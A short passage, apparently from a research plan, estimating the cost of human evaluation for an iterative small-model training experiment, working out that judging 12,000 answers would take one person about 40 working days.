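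Training small models this way would be fairly cheap because the loop needs few human labels. Most of the expense would be the outside judging. Three kinds of judge with two copies each make six lines of models, and checking 400 answers from each line at rounds 0, 1, 5, 10 and 20 means judging 12,000 answers. A person who can judge 300 a day would need 40 working days, and repeating the experiment with other random seeds would multiply that.
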